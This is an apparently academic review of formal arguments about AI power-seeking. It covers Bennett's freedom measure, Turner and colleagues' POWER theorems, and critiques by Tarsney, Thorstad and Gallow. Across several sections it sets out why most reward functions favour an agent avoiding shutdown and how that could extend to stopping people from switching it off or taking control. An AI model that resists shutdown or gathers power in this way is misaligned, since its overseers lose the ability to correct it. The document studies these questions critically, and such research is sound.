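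Bennett (2026) applies weakness to neural networks in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* He compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. The correlation between weakness and generalisation was .37 on a standard set of handwritten digits and .38 on a similar set of clothing pictures. Simplicity did not predict generalisation on the digits but had some predictive value on the clothing. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in generalisation between networks unexplained.

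### Freedom as a count of permissions

In August 2026 Bennett worked out freedom exactly for programs that generate outputs, such as images or text, in response to a context, such as a prompt. The vocabulary consists of exclusions of the form "never give this output in this context", and a policy is a list of exclusions that leaves at least one output in every context. If a policy permits a outputs in some context, one can narrow it to any non-empty subset of them, and there are 2ᵃ − 1 of those. The choices in different contexts are independent, so the policy's freedom is the product

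(2ᵃ¹ − 1) × (2ᵃ² − 1) × …

where a1, a2 and so on are the numbers of outputs it permits in each context. For the cleaning robot, the contexts could be rooms and the outputs its three routes. A policy that permits all three routes in a single room has a freedom of 7. If it permits two routes in each of two rooms, its freedom is 3 × 3 = 9.

Bennett then supposes that each context the learner has not seen will bring a demand, which is a non-empty set of outputs drawn at random. Every such set is equally likely, and the draws are independent across contexts. A policy is compatible if it permits every output in every demand. A room with three routes has seven possible demands. A policy that permits two of the routes is compatible with three of those demands, and one that permits all three routes is compatible with all seven. In general, if a context has b possible outputs and the policy permits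 a of them, the chance of compatibility in that context is (2ᵃ − 1)/(2ᵇ − 1), and the chances multiply across contexts. The denominator is the same for every policy, so among policies that match the contexts already seen, the probability of compatibility is proportional to freedom.

The 2023 formula fits this calculation, in which Bennett explicitly assumes that the demands do not penalise extra permissions. The best policy is therefore to permit everything in every unseen context. A robot that did so would meet every demand with certainty, including in a room where the direct route breaks a protected vase.

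Suppose instead that the owner has an exact set of acceptable routes in mind for each new room, and all seven non-empty sets are equally likely. Every policy then has a one-in-seven chance of matching the owner's set, however many routes it permits. Bennett's result covers only demands, and he acknowledges that a theorem about exact correctness would need to include which outputs are forbidden.

The form of the demands also matters. Take two policies for three unseen prompts, each with eight possible answers:

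| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers permitted for each prompt | 1, 1 and 8 | 3, 3 and 3 |
| Total answers permitted | 10 | 9 |
| Exclusions in the policy | 14 | 15 |
| Freedom | 255 | 343 |

Policy B is more likely to be compatible when every prompt has its own random demand, because A is very restrictive on two of the three prompts. But if there is only one demand, for a single answer to a single prompt chosen at random, A permits it with probability 10/24 and B with probability 9/24. Bennett notes that pooling demands across contexts in this way can reverse the ordering by freedom.

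### Simplicity, entropy and sampling

The two policies also show how weakness differs from simplicity. Bennett measures the length of a policy by the number of programs in it, so a learner that prefers short policies would choose A, while one that prefers weak policies would choose B. His example in ordinary language is "all things are blue crabs", which is simple but far from weak.

The 2023 paper also gives a formal counterexample, in which the weakest policy contains two programs and the shortest contains one. The example's language lists only six statements. But by Bennett's definition, every part of a statement is also a statement, because programs that can all be true together can also be true in smaller groups. Once the parts are included, the one-program policy has 112 completions and the two-program policy has 77, so the shorter policy is also the weaker one. The example therefore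 doesn't show that weakness differs from simplicity, though policies A and B do.

Freedom differs from entropy because it ignores how often a policy produces each permitted output. Bennett gives an example with three valid outputs, each equally likely to be the one wanted, and a generator that gets two attempts:

| | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each output | .5, .5, 0 | .998, .001, .001 |
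| Freedom | 3 | 7 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | about 0.02 bits |
| Chance of producing the wanted output | .50 | .33 |

The second generator has more freedom but does worse, because it almost always repeats the same output. Entropy ranks the two correctly here. Bennett proves that entropy and freedom are highest for the same generator in one symmetric case, where all valid outputs are equally likely to be wanted and the generator produces no others. An even spread over the valid outputs then maximises both measures, along with the chance of success with two or more attempts. In other cases, entropy and freedom can rank generators differently. Given enough attempts, even a very rare output will eventually appear, so success in that limit depends on which outputs the generator can produce at all.

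### Experiments with explorative models

Bennett's 2026 experiments use Explorative Modeling, a training method that Gladstone, Ji and Du described earlier that year. At each step the model generates K outputs, and training adjusts it using only the output closest to the example. With K = 1, a model that always gives one common answer can score as well as a model that gives a wide range of answers, but as K increases, a wider range starts to improve the score.

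Bennett first tested whether a larger K makes trained networks freer. He trained 144 small networks on tasks with twelve possible outputs, all valid, using six values of K from 1 to 32. He drew 240 outputs from each network in each of many contexts, and counted an output as permitted if it appeared at least once. When every output was equally likely to be the target, networks trained with K = 1 had the lowest possible freedom score, and by K = 16 the networks produced all twelve outputs.

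When the likely targets varied with the context, freedom rose with each increase in K, but the chance of producing the target within eight attempts rose from .32 at K = 1 to .71 at K = 8 and then fell to .65 at K = 32. Freedom and sampled performance can therefore diverge in trained networks as well as in the three-output example. Bennett also simulated random future demands and found that the networks met them almost exactly as often as his formula predicts. Since he drew the demands from the distribution that the theorem assumes, this confirms the formula's arithmetic but doesn't test whether real demands follow that distribution.

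In the second experiment, Bennett used freedom to choose among trained models. He set up 30 artificial worlds, again with twelve outputs, and trained 48 models for each. A few outputs were common in the training data and the rest were rare, but all twelve were equally common in the new contexts used for the test. One selector took the model that did best on held-out data resembling the training data. The other ranked only the models scoring within 3% of that best result, using an estimate of their freedom.

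| Average over 30 worlds | Selected by validation | Selected by freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Success within eight attempts, new contexts | .317 | .389 |
| Success within eight attempts, original contexts | .787 | .765 |
| Outputs in use, new contexts | 5.8 | 8.5 |

The freedom selector did better in 29 of the 30 worlds. Bennett lists several limits on this result. The freedom selector had access to 256 of the new contexts, without their answers, while the validation selector had none. He also used the same 240 outputs per context both to choose the models and to estimate their performance, so a lucky draw could have helped a model get chosen and also raised its estimated performance. The two selectors also tended to choose models trained in different ways. Validation always chose K = 8, while freedom chose K = 16 in 29 worlds, and freedom's choices had used about 43% more training samples on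 average.

When Bennett made the selectors compare models with the same K and the same amount of training, the advantage shrank from .072 to .006, though its average stayed positive in every world. He had not planned this check, and it left each selector only four models to choose from at a time. Even so, it suggests that most of the original gain came from choosing a larger K or a different stopping point. The new contexts also called for all twelve outputs equally often, so, as in the theorem, a model could not go wrong by permitting too many.

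No independent replication of the 2023 or 2026 experiments appears to have been published, and Simmons's reply seems to be the only published critique by another researcher. Bennett recommends that a replication use separate outputs for selecting and testing models, and fix K and the amount of training in advance.

### Fixing the language

Bennett's main objection to simplicity is that it depends on the language. If a vocabulary contained every possible program, each statement would have a single program true in exactly the same states, so every policy could be equally short. Simplicity can differ between policies only because real vocabularies are finite. He suggests that people and organisms tend to have vocabularies in which widely useful rules are also short. For example, someone who had to build a language from 100 words would choose words with many uses and leave out "lantern" and "erudite".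 On this account, short hypotheses often generalise well because they are often weak, not because they are short.

Weakness also depends on language. Changing a network's internal parameters doesn't affect its freedom as long as it behaves the same way, but changing the list of outputs can change which policy is freer. Suppose one policy allows the robot to take the direct route or the door, while another allows only going round. With three routes on the list, the first policy has a freedom of 3 and the second has a freedom of 1. If the designer instead lists three separate paths for going round, the first still has 3 but the second now has 7, even though the robot can do the same things under each policy as before. Bennett accepts that changing the language changes the numbers, and he requires everyone comparing policies to use one language, fixed beforehand. This keeps comparisons consistent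 but doesn't settle which language to use.

A typical large language model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so by a strict count it permits everything and all such models are equally free. Ranking them requires a cutoff for how probable an output must be to count as permitted. With a cutoff of 1%, the second generator in Bennett's three-output example would have a freedom of 1 rather than 7 and would rank below the first.

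## Why most goals favour keeping options open

Bennett's freedom counts the outputs that a policy permits, whether or not they are ever used. The theorems about power-seeking concern what an agent does in pursuit of a goal. They grew out of an informal claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, some means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and developing better technology.

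In the same paper, Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer a very capable AI system's goals from its capability. We may still be able to predict some of what it does, because whether its goal is to make paperclips or fetch coffee, it can't achieve that goal after someone has switched it off.

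Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what it requires, the chance of failure and the alternatives. A formal version of the thesis therefore has to distinguish how useful a position would be from whether going there is the best choice, and Turner and colleagues define the two separately.

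### A fork with three branches

They illustrate their definitions with a small environment. An agent starts at a fork, where it can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Switching off puts it in a terminal state, which it can never leave, and it can't return to the fork from either room. Each room has a lower spot and an upper spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower spot, but it has to step back down immediately after stepping to the upper one.

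A policy's visit distribution is how often the agent visits each state under that policy, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ of a visit. If γ is 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, discounted visits to it. An agent that starts in the lower left spot and keeps stepping up and down makes about 5.3 discounted visits to the lower spot and 4.7 to the upper one. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions available to it from there.

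Turner and colleagues can ignore a visit distribution if no reward function makes it the single best choice. For example, they can ignore stepping up and down in the right-hand room, because staying in the better of the two spots always gives at least as much reward. In the left-hand room, stepping up and down can be the best choice, since the agent has no other way to keep collecting the upper spot's reward.

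The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward at s, V*(s) is the optimal value from s, and the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

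Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, which Turner and colleagues point out is the maximum-entropy distribution. An agent that is off collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in whichever spot has the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so this average is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. An agent that starts in the lower left spot can be in the upper spot only on every other step, so its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

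| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay off | 0.50 |
| Lower left spot | Stay, or step up and down | 0.59 |
| Lower right spot | Stay, move up and stay there, or step up and down | 0.67 |

These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only a reward function that rewards being off, the off state has the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that did not rest on one choice of distribution, so they counted reward functions in groups.

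### Counting by rearrangement

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the count with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is the best outcome in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. The split is the same for any three different numbers.

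The rearranged versions of a reward function make up its orbit. Turner and colleagues compare each version to a vote for whichever of two actions it makes better. They say that "most" reward functions favour action A over action B if, in every orbit, A gets at least as many votes as B. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties.

Most reward functions favour the right-hand room over the left because the right-hand room contains a copy of the left. If we swap the reward of each place on the left with that of its counterpart on the right, the agent can do on the right whatever it could have done on the left before the swap, for the same total reward. So if going left was strictly better before the swap, going right is strictly better after it. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions that favour left cannot become the same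 one that favours right. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many versions that favour right as favour left. The agent can also stay in the upper right spot, which has no counterpart on the left, and this gives the right-hand room a strict majority in some orbits.

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 generalises this argument. If the options that follow action A contain a copy of those that follow action B, and the agent cannot reach the states involved in any other way, then A is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate. Under a similar condition, A also leads to states with more POWER under most distributions of reward functions.

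Exact copies of whole sets of options are rare, so Theorem 6.13 uses a weaker condition. It applies to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. Rewards collected along the way make no difference to such an agent, so we only have to compare the loops in which it could settle, such as staying in one state or moving back and forth between two. If one set of loops contains a copy of another set and shares no states with the remaining loops, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Being switched off is a terminal state with only one loop, so most reward functions make it best to avoid being switched off, as long as the agent could settle in some other single state. In Pac-Man, a player who survives can reach thousands of loops.

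If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, an agent at the fork that maximises its long-run average reward does best by going right for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29%, and switching itself off for 24%. Staying on is therefore best for about 76% of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also apply their result to a room with a vase. It suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so would leave fewer options. The cleaning robot that earned 1 for each minute on the far side of the room is an exception, since it did best by knocking the vase over. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to orbits of reward functions and doesn't specify which member of an orbit a designer has picked.

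### What the theorems leave out

The proofs assume a fixed environment with finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

Even within these limits, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one that most reward functions favour. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The first gives access to three possible end states, and the second gives more direct access to two of the same three. Moving to the first is therefore optimal only if the agent's favourite is the end state that is unavailable from the second, which has a probability of 1/3.

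The theorems also don't depend on agents having a drive for power. An agent that goes right at the fork doesn't have to value having options. It may be heading for one particular spot that happens to be in the part of the environment with more spots, and it gives up the alternatives when it settles there. The tendency appears only when we compare many agents with different goals.

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal either. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever its settings make it choose from a small set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings makes it choose from a larger set instead. If n rearrangements always work and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. A procedure that picks an outcome at random is retargetable, and so is one that dies only when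 a six-position dial is set to 1, but one that always chooses to die is not. Their next example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of rooms. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward cannot redirect it to another room. An algorithm that explores a few rooms further will stay for a key if keys earn more reward than swords, and will leave if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can train an agent for many tasks.

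### How far options can be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a finite tree of choices and chance events instead of states and discounted rewards. An agent moves through the tree until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function can assign any numbers to the outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and it is more powerful if this set is larger.

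Tarsney asks what an agent with a random utility function would do. Tarsney assumes only three things about how the utilities are distributed: swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability, no range of assignments has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The answer depends on what makes one set of lotteries larger than another.

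| Why position A is more powerful than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends the lotteries that B offers in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others, after one relabels the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
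| A extends B's lotteries in every direction, after one relabels the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A |

More money or computing power might extend the range of lotteries open to an agent in every direction, by raising its chance of success at anything it tries. Survival, at least, fits the first row, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving one could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing.

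Gallow had already warned that such results risk being trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena on the same terms, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek that. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary but replies that they have consequences for agents that must give something up to gain power. If the lotteries available in A extend those available in B in every direction, any agent that cares about anything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance of being in A.

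A more serious limit is that most real choices close some possibilities and open others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome will prefer the first position, because its chance of being satisfied is 1 there and only 5/6 in the second. But an agent that wants only one of the four will prefer the second, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing which sort of goal is more common. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict such choices. Any measure that gives a complete ranking, as POWER does for a fixed distribution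 of reward functions, therefore includes assumptions about which goals are likely.

The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. That position is at least as good as any other for every utility function, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of overwhelming control. It may be of very little use in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things such as a quiet private life. Tarsney leaves open which world to expect, and does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

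### From staying on to taking control

The main concern about power-seeking AI is that it will take control away from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that agents would pursue power so far that success would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically. Most people want some power, but very few want to rule the world. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

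Thorstad objects that the theorems, which show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, don't explain why an agent would try to disempower people. They might explain why an agent that was already trying would be hard to stop. But an agent could also avoid being switched off because it wants to save the whales, or to help people. Turner and colleagues link avoiding shutdown to disempowering others by conjecturing that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and they write that they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

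Tarsney's discussion of conflict offers the best reply. One agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each will go along with whatever another suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. This is the case when people try to switch off an agent that wants to stay on. If the agent can reliably stop them, it has already taken a decision away from them. This narrows the gap that Thorstad identifies but doesn't close it, because an agent could stop people from switching it off and leave everything else alone. How much further it would go depends on what it wants and how much resistance it expects.

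Gallow finds that an agent with random desires will tend to choose actions that allow for more choices later on. Suppose the agent can take one prize today and end the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If it cares only about which prize it gets, today's prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will usually wait. But Gallow questions whether getting rid of people would keep options open. A future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents who deliberate tend to give one decisions to make. A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, and the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance.

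One can answer that the number of decisions an agent faces is a poor measure of how much it can achieve. Someone in a crowded office may make decisions all day and still be unable to bring about most of what she wants, because her colleagues can block it. POWER and Tarsney's measures both concern what the agent can bring about, and removing people who might interfere could increase that. It would also rule out every outcome that requires people, such as trade or conversation. The futures with and without people therefore each offer options that the other lacks. This supports Gallow's own view that the effect is unclear.

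Gallow adds that a bias towards later choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will often play. The example depends on the safe option leaving nothing more to choose. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to decide than risking death does, though Gallow is right that this is a fact about the situation rather than about rationality.

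### Dreamland

Thorstad next replaces the off state in this fork with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and Proposition 6.9 then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland over both rooms. With independent uniform rewards and ten dream states in which the agent can stay, Dreamland is the best choice under about 76% of reward functions for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, compared with 24% for the single off state in the original fork.

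Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case anyone worried about shutdown could simply offer Dreamland as an alternative. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and value them alike. But then a region with more states isn't necessarily more attractive, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

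Counting rearrangements treats every state equally, so the result depends on how finely the modeller has divided up the world. A modeller who divides "off" into ten kinds of sheep-counting changes how many reward functions favour it. Kelly raised the same difficulty about colours.

A defender of the theorems can take the second side of the dilemma and count something other than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on which items the player is carrying at the end, so extra screens that show the same items make no difference. Leaving the first room still gives the player more to choose from, because it makes a sword available as well as a key. Dreamland contains no swords or keys, so no rearrangement of the items' values would send an agent there, however many dream states it contained. If the goals of real AI systems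 mostly concern things in the outside world, such as money, buildings or people, an agent has little influence over what it cares about whether it is switched off or in Dreamland.

That reply saves a version of the argument, but it requires an assumption about what agents care about. Thorstad and Gallow both maintain that the case for power-seeking needs such assumptions. This one is modest, since people build AI systems largely to affect the outside world, but it has to come from knowledge of those systems, not from the theorems.

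### Goals an agent might have had

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent from rearranged reward functions. An agent that values being off at 3 and nothing else at more than 2 will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad illustrates this with a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he had an even chance of becoming one, since his upbringing and capacity for moral learning shaped his values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements of his values that would favour crime, but would hardly change the chance that he commits a crime.

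Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer might also add a penalty for gaining power. They answer that a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. Turner and Tadepalli go further and suggest that different reward settings would train different goals into a capable agent, which would make some of the rearrangements real possibilities. They label this speculation and acknowledge that a trained agent might not have the reward function as its goal.

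The disagreement is then about how well training selects goals. Thorstad thinks that an intelligent system could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity. To show that current systems understand such things, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner (2022) had already answered this kind of argument in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it knows what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with real opportunities to gain power.

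Thorstad's objection does show that the share of an orbit should not be read as a probability. The 24% figure for switching off at the fork is not an estimate of how many AI systems would accept shutdown. The count is informative when there is reason to think the process that produced an agent's goal did not favour one arrangement over another. There is no such reason when a designer chooses the goal directly and gets it right. When a system learns its goal from examples, whether there is such a reason depends on which goals the training leaves open and how the learner chooses among them.

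## Whether uncommitted learning leads to option preservation

The arguments for weak policies and for power-seeking both rest on the fact that, if every target is equally likely, a larger set is more likely to contain the right one. With twelve equally likely targets, for example, a set of nine contains the right one 75% of the time, and a set of three 25% of the time.

### The same arithmetic, counting different things

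For Bennett, the twelve possibilities could be outputs, and the target could be an output that someone later demands. For Turner and colleagues, they could be states where an agent can settle, and the target is the state with the highest reward. Suppose one door leads to nine of these states and another to the remaining three. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will choose the first door 75% of the time.

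Bennett's theorem doesn't match the doors example perfectly. In the theorem, a demand can be any non-empty set of outputs, and the policy has to permit every output in that set. A policy that permits nine of the twelve outputs is compatible with 511 of the 4,095 possible demands, 73 times as many as the 7 compatible with a policy that permits three. The agent at the doors needs just one good outcome, so the larger set is only three times as likely to suit it.

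| | Weak policy | Position with many options |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure counts | Further commitments compatible with the policy | Outcomes the agent can still reach |
| What is unknown | What someone will demand | Which outcome the agent's goal favours |
| Who doesn't know it | The learner | An outside observer |
| Who chooses from the set | Whoever makes the demand | The agent |
| What the choice changes | What the learner rules out | What can still happen in the world |

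The two counts can also rank the cleaning robot's policies in opposite orders. In the room with the vase, permitting all three routes gives a freedom of 7, while permitting only the long way round gives 1. If the robot picks at random among the permitted routes, it breaks the vase a third of the time under the first policy and never under the second. To be sure of not breaking the vase, the robot must exclude the direct route, and excluding any route lowers its freedom.

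Both arguments treat the possible targets alike because nobody knows which one is real. Tarsney defends the symmetry in his model as representing our ignorance of an agent's final goals. Both arguments are therefore open to Kelly's objection about how to divide up the possibilities. Relying on ignorance also limits what the similarity between the arguments can explain, because an observer's ignorance has no effect on the agent, which would go through the same door if the observer learned its goal. For uncommitted learning to cause option preservation, the openness has to be in the agent itself or in the process that produced it.

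### When an agent expects to learn its goal

Suppose an agent is unsure which reward function it should serve. Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward function R. Whatever R turns out to be, the best policy for that R does at least as well as any policy fixed in advance. This remains true after averaging over reward functions, and it applies to every fixed policy, including the one with the best average. Therefore

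average over R of [best V(π, R)] ≥ best over π of [average V(π, R)]

The left side is what the agent can expect if it learns R before choosing a policy, and the right side is what it can expect if it never learns R. The two sides are equal only when a single policy is best under almost every reward function the agent considers possible.

Turner and colleagues define POWER using the average, over possible reward functions, of the value an agent could get if it knew its reward before choosing a policy. An agent that will never learn its reward has to choose the single policy with the highest average value. This is simpler to calculate because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the agent can replace each state's reward with its average and proceed as if it were certain of the reward.

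The fork from the previous section, with the same independent rewards between 0 and 1, shows how much difference this makes. The agent must choose between switching itself off and entering the right-hand room, and someone may tell it about the rewards just after it leaves the fork.

| What the agent will learn | Expected reward per step if off | Expected reward per step in the right-hand room |
|---|---|---|
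| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The reward of one spot in the room | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| The rewards of both spots | 1/2 | 2/3 |

An agent that will learn both rewards would accept a loss of up to 1/6 of a unit of reward per step to enter the room. An agent that will learn neither is indifferent to entering, even though it is equally uncertain and has the same number of places to go. The figure of 5/8 comes from an agent that knows the reward in one spot, stays there if that reward is above 1/2, and otherwise goes to the other spot.

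Delay reduces the value of the room. If the agent learns both rewards t steps after entering, its average reward per step, with later rewards discounted, is 1/2 + γᵗ/6. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps removes about two thirds of the 1/6 advantage of learning them immediately.

The cleaning robot from the earlier case faces a similar choice. Breaking a protected vase is as bad as a six-minute delay, going round adds four minutes, and the vase has a one-half chance of being protected. If the robot has to act now, it breaks the vase, for an expected loss of three minutes. A robot that waits for a note about whether the vase is protected loses nothing if it is unprotected and four minutes if it is protected, which averages two minutes, plus the wait. The robot should therefore leave the vase alone if such a note will arrive in less than a minute, but break it if no note is coming, even though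 its beliefs are the same in both cases.

Greater uncertainty doesn't always make waiting more worthwhile. Uncertainty, measured by entropy, is highest when the robot thinks there is a one-half chance that the vase is protected, and it should then wait up to 60 seconds for the note. If it thinks the chance is two-thirds, it should wait longer, up to 80 seconds. At 90% it should wait up to 24 seconds, and if it is certain either way it should not wait at all. The value of the note depends on how likely it is to change the robot's decision and how much that change would save, which entropy doesn't measure.

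### Irreversible choices in economics

Economists worked out this effect in the 1970s while studying decisions such as whether to dam a river. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more can count against irreversible development even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Suppose that developing a valley brings benefits of 10 now and 10 later. Leaving it wild brings 7 now and either 0 or 18 later, with equal probability. The planner will learn which before deciding whether to develop the valley later.

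| Plan | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 20 |
| Leave it wild now, then develop whatever happens | 17 |
| Leave it wild throughout | 16 |
| Leave it wild now, then decide in the light of the news | 21 |

A planner who ignored the coming news would develop the valley at once. The news raises the value of waiting from 17 to 21, and the difference of 4 is the quasi-option value. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. He called this tendency the irreversibility effect.

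A result from Turner and colleagues fits this focus on irreversibility. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If the robot is patient, unlocking a door that it can lock again therefore hardly changes its POWER, but breaking the vase can change it a lot.

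Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked in the other direction, from preferences to uncertainty. He considered someone who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. Suppose this person never ranks a menu below a shorter one that it contains. Suppose also that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. Kreps proved that such a person chooses between menus as if unsure of their future tastes, adding up the value of each menu's best dish under every taste they might turn out to have. This sum has the same form as the left side of the inequality.

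Kreps's result is only that a person who prefers to keep options open acts as if they were uncertain. The person may keep a long menu from habit, or because somebody else will be ordering. So if an AI system keeps its options open, we can't conclude that it is uncertain about its goal.

The inequality gives one route from least-commitment learning to option preservation. A learner that has not decided whether anyone protects vases gains something by leaving a vase whole, provided that the answer could change what it does and will arrive while it can still act on it. If it decides early that nobody protects vases, it has nothing left to find out and loses this reason to preserve the vase. In the off-switch game, a model of a robot that can let a person switch it off, this kind of uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer.

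Uncertainty can also lead a robot to destroy options. If the robot can find out whether the owner minds only by breaking the vase and watching the reaction, its uncertainty gives it a reason to break the vase. Delay may also close options, such as buying something from a shop that is about to shut.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training can leave several goals possible even when the resulting agent is certain of its goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent's action in every training state is optimal. This set is a version space in which the hypotheses are reward functions and the data are the agent's actions in the training states.

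One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set of reward functions consistent with training includes some that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

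Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. They assume that the agent cannot return to any state it encountered in training, that no state has a negative reward, and that training has given the agent a goal drawn at random from the training-compatible set. Shutting down gives the agent one last reward and ends the episode.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutting down is the best action under some compatible goal, and the agent could instead reach a state and keep returning to it. If the agent is patient enough, the discounted number of visits to that state will be more than one. Shutdown earns its reward only once, so for shutdown to be best, its reward must be higher than that state's. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one more than once by staying on, so it no longer shuts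 down. The swap doesn't change any reward from training, so the new goal is still compatible with training. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on, or 90% if n is 9.

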